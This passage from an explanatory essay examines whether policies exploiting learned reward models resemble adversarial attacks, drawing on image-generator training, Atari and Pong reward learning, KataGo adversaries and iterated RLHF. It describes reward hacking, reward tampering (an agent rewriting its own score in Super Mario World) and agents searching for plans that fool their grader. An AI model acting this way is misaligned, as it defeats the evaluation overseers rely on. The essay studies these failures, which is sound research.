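This is positive unless the gradient of the error points strongly against the gradient of quality. In the earlier example with the score x + 5y, error accounts for 96% of the score gained in the first tiny step, yet the true objective rises before it falls.

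An initial improvement is therefore compatible with the adversarial explanation. But it makes errors harder to identify, because the correct answer may have changed. Bukharin and colleagues define an adversarial example for a reward model as a response with a high score and low quality, however much it differs from an ordinary response. They use disagreement between two reward models as a sign of low quality. This works only for extreme responses. Disagreement correlated at −0.70 with the gold model's score on the responses from their attack, but at −0.05 on ordinary ones.

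In the experiments, the reward model's large errors came from new content, not from small changes alone. Replacing words with synonyms reversed its correct ranking of two answers in 18.8% of attacks on test prompts, but never produced an answer that scored above average on the reward model and very low on the gold model. A reworded answer is usually about as good as the original, so overrating it is a small mistake.

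A policy can also move far enough to exploit errors that have little to do with adversarial directions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that far from their training data, typical networks extrapolate linearly, so the estimated reward goes to plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. At that distance, even a gentle slope in the wrong direction produces a large error. An attack limited to 0.01 per pixel stays too close to the original input to reach such errors, so the comparison with small attacks explains little about them.

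### One policy has to serve many prompts

An attacker can design a separate change for each photograph, but a generator uses the same weights for every picture, so training tends to produce simple flaws that raise the score of almost any picture.

A similar constraint applies to universal adversarial perturbations, each of which fools a classifier on most images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared them with ordinary perturbations in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using a classifier for ten groups of ImageNet classes. Ordinary perturbations looked meaningless even when magnified, while universal ones contained recognizable parts of the target class, such as dog heads and the outlines of cars. When shifted by more than eight pixels, ordinary perturbations did no better than chance, but universal ones kept some of their effect. *Understanding Adversarial Examples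 from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) similarly reports that universal perturbations behave like features of a class and image-specific ones like noise.

Park, Wei and colleagues then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled images, but made several images share each perturbation. The table shows how accurately a new classifier trained on the altered images recognized ordinary ones; guessing would give 10%.

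| Images used to design each perturbation | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 to 8 | 57–61% |
| 16 | 34% |
| 32 | 22% |
| 256 | 19% |

The universal perturbations looked more meaningful to people but contained fewer of the patterns that help a classifier on ordinary images, and they fooled other networks less often. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that pathwise training favours flaws common to many evaluators because its changes have to work on many pictures. An exploit that works on every prompt could still be peculiar to one reward model, in which case a second reward model would have a better chance of catching it. The evidence is indirect because a universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image, while a generator can adapt a flaw to each picture.

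The number of images mattered more than their variety. Accuracy was 27.1% with perturbations designed for a single subclass, not much above the 23.2% with perturbations designed for randomly chosen images. Even a generator trained on a narrow range of prompts may therefore learn simple exploits, because they have to work on the many images that different noise draws produce.

A policy that must handle many prompts can still exploit its evaluator, but it is more likely to do so with garish colours or one repeated texture than with a separate pattern of static for each picture.

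### Some errors are already in the ratings

Making a reward model robust to adversarial examples doesn't correct the mistakes of the people who rated the pictures. Suppose raters who see two equally good pictures choose the more saturated one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives the more saturated picture an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of this advantage more precise. Adversarial training doesn't remove it either, because the score accurately predicts what raters choose.

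Other errors come from missing criteria. Leike and colleagues warn that a reward model that captures most but not all of an objective can lead an agent to degenerate solutions. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an example from the video game Pong. When the reward model learned only from feedback collected at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Returning the ball is normal play, but the reward model had not learned that scoring matters.

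Such errors can affect a large share of ordinary behaviour. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison of learned and true rewards in nine Atari games. The two agreed well in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert but poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. A policy playing Breakout can find a mistake in its reward without an unusual input, and so can an image generator whose reward model scores extra limbs as highly as normal ones.

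The most serious weakness in the adversarial explanation is that a flaw may come from the raters' own preferences. If raters prefer saturated pictures, that preference explains why a policy makes colours garish, and the comparison with adversarial examples adds nothing. The input gradient may still explain how quickly the policy learns to do this, but policies trained on sampled scores develop the same flaws.

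### An agent may have to act to change the evaluator's input

Leike and colleagues list adversarial inputs as one possible source of reward hacking. They add that, unlike in most research on adversarial examples, an agent may not be free to create any input it likes. It has to find a way to bring about the right observations in its environment. If a reward model rates a robot arm from camera images, for example, the arm can change those images only by moving itself or other objects.

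In the earlier notation, the action a affects the camera image y through the physical world, so the pathwise gradient has an extra factor:

∂r/∂θ = (∂a/∂θ)ᵀ (∂y/∂a)ᵀ ∂r/∂y

The middle factor is usually unknown, so pathwise training needs a learned model of the environment to estimate it. Even if developers knew it exactly, a single action of a seven-joint arm could change the image in only seven independent directions. If those directions were random, Godfrey and colleagues' formula implies that fooling the evaluator of a 512 × 512 colour image would take a change about 335 times the length needed with full control of the pixels. Real movements don't change the image in random directions, but it's hard to see how an arm could produce pixel-level static.

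An image generator has no such obstacle, because its output is the evaluator's input. An actor trained through a critic is in between, because it chooses the action that the critic scores but not the state. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents whose reward model scores the results of their actions, and hardly at all to the image generators that provide most of the evidence on pathwise training.

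Having to act in an environment isn't complete protection either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but couldn't use its gradients, and they could change its input only by making legal moves. One adversary won 91% of its games against a strong version of KataGo after training with 6% as much computation as that version. It had learned to set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo isn't a reward model, but the result shows that trial and error can find adversarial inputs even with limited control over the input.

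An agent acting in an environment can also have ways to cheat that an image generator lacks. Leike and colleagues call interference with the process that computes the reward "reward tampering". In Super Mario World, for example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues describe existing examples of reward tampering as somewhat contrived.

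### Developers can retrain the evaluator

Many attacks target a fixed classifier, but a developer who notices that a policy is exploiting a reward model can have people rate the new outputs and retrain the reward model on them, much as real rewards correct a critic. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports persistent reward hacking only when the researchers stopped collecting new feedback.

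*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much retraining the reward model helps a small language model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and optimized the policy against it with PPO.

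In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every method.

The most reliable method kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the policy from its original weights each round. When the policy instead continued from its latest weights, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. So correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily correct a policy that has already exploited it.

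Retraining the evaluator on new ratings is the strongest reason to doubt that the comparison with adversarial examples matters in practice. If the ratings arrive in time, a policy may never exploit most of the evaluator's errors.

### How many new ratings would it take?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a March 2023 essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploitable evaluators undermine many plans for making AI systems safe. It distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. A reward model is a helper, and training directly rewards the main system for exploiting it. The essay therefore rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but only low to medium for imitation learning, in which the main system copies demonstrations.

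According to the essay, people can correct a reward model during training, but the policy may hack it faster than they can respond. The policy doesn't have to be sophisticated, because the "adversary" may just be stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary procedure for training a network. People can also miss a flaw, and then their ratings reinforce it.

Critics reply that a reward model only needs to be right on average about the current policy's outputs, not withstand every possible attack. Each round of ratings slightly widens the range of outputs it scores accurately, which lets training continue a little longer. On this view, poor robustness is a problem of sample efficiency because developers need more ratings for the same progress, and larger models seem to need fewer. The critics accept that the human raters must be hard to fool.

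The other side answers that the number of ratings needed could grow exponentially with the number of possible defects. Suppose that each flawed output has some combination of 20 possible defects. If the reward model learns to recognize a defect wherever it occurs, about 20 corrections may be enough, but if people have to correct every combination separately, they need more than a million. The reward model would then save no work compared with rating the policy's outputs directly. The other side also sees no reason why occasional corrections should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which has improved robustness but left networks vulnerable.

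Tseng and colleagues' results in Go look closer to the demanding case. For nine rounds, they trained an adversary and then trained KataGo to resist it. After each round, KataGo won over 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained against, if it searched enough positions before each move. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, then beat the final version in 81% of games when KataGo searched a moderate number of positions. All ten adversaries used variants of the same trick, which involves a ring-shaped group of stones. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one didn't reliably extend to the next.

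This doesn't refute the critics. The new adversary could train against a fixed opponent for as long as it needed, whereas a reward model only has to stay accurate on a policy's outputs between two rounds of ratings. How serious the problem is depends on how much the policy changes in that time.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares attack and defence by the computation each requires, rather than by ratings. For a language model of a given size, doubling the amount of adversarial training less than doubles the computation an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate. If the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, making attacks take ten times as much computation would require a hundred times as much training. The defender's computation would grow faster than the attacker's, but not exponentially. Larger models also did better,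 and if that trend continues, attack will eventually require more computation than defence.

Theoretical work on learning from comparisons also involves an exponential, but with a different cause. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that earlier guarantees required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the range of the reward. If people prefer one answer to another 99% of the time, the rewards differ by ln 99, or about 4.6, and the exponential of that difference is 99. At 99.9%, it is 999. Some researchers had conjectured that this growth was unavoidable, but the paper gives an algorithm that avoids it. The result concerns how efficiently a policy explores, so it doesn't show how many ratings are needed to correct an evaluator's flaws.

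Pathwise training leaves less time to collect human ratings. ImageReward's annotators got through about 150 prompts a day, while Zhang and colleagues' ReFL run levelled off in 6.9 hours. If training runs without a break, people can rate very little before it ends. Developers can pause training to collect ratings, and then the number of rounds needed matters far more than the speed of each one. No published experiment seems to compare how many rounds pathwise and sampling-based training need.

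One proposal is to use each policy that hacks the reward model only to find the model's errors. Developers would train a policy on the current reward model, have people rate its outputs, and retrain the reward model on those ratings. They would then return the policy to its last checkpoint and train it again, so that exploiting the discovered flaws has no lasting effect on its weights. The number of extra ratings needed would indicate how much extra work the reward model's lack of robustness creates. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method is similar, since it discards the old policy in every round.

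### Trained by a grader or motivated by one

Some alignment researchers make a broader argument about agents that aim for plans a grader rates highly. They argue that such an agent searches for plans that fool the grader, however simple the task. If the task is to make diamonds, the agent's goal is a high estimate of the number of diamonds, and misleading the grader may be the easiest way to get that estimate.

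These researchers don't expect a smarter grader to solve the problem. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. That may stop being true when the agent has a model of how the grader works and chooses plans for their effect on the grader.

This problem gets worse the more widely the agent searches. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of three plans is overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 4.9. An agent that compares a few sensible plans can therefore use an imperfect grader without much harm, but searching a vast space of plans for the highest rating is dangerous.

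The argument deliberately leaves out grading that happens only during training. An art student who wants to paint well may use the teacher's marks to improve, while one who wants high marks may study the teacher's weaknesses. Both learn from marks, but only the second is motivated by them and has a reason to keep looking for new weaknesses.

Pathwise training uses the evaluator as a grader, whose gradient changes the generator's weights. After training, the generator turns noise into pictures without using the evaluator or comparing alternatives. It may have learned to make garish pictures, but the training procedure doesn't require it to represent the score or aim for it. The argument about motivation therefore gives no reason to expect such a generator to find new flaws after training.

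During training, however, the optimizer does search for weights that give the highest average score. Unless developers add a penalty, it pursues gains from scoring errors just as it pursues gains from better pictures. In that respect, training behaves like the agent in the argument, although the generator it produces need not.

The argument applies better to methods that consult the evaluator while making each picture. Noise optimization, classifier guidance and best-of-n all use the evaluator's scores or gradients to shape or select the final output, so they can find a new error with every prompt. They still differ from a motivated agent because the developer decides how far the search goes. Eyring and colleagues, for instance, stop theirs after 50 steps.
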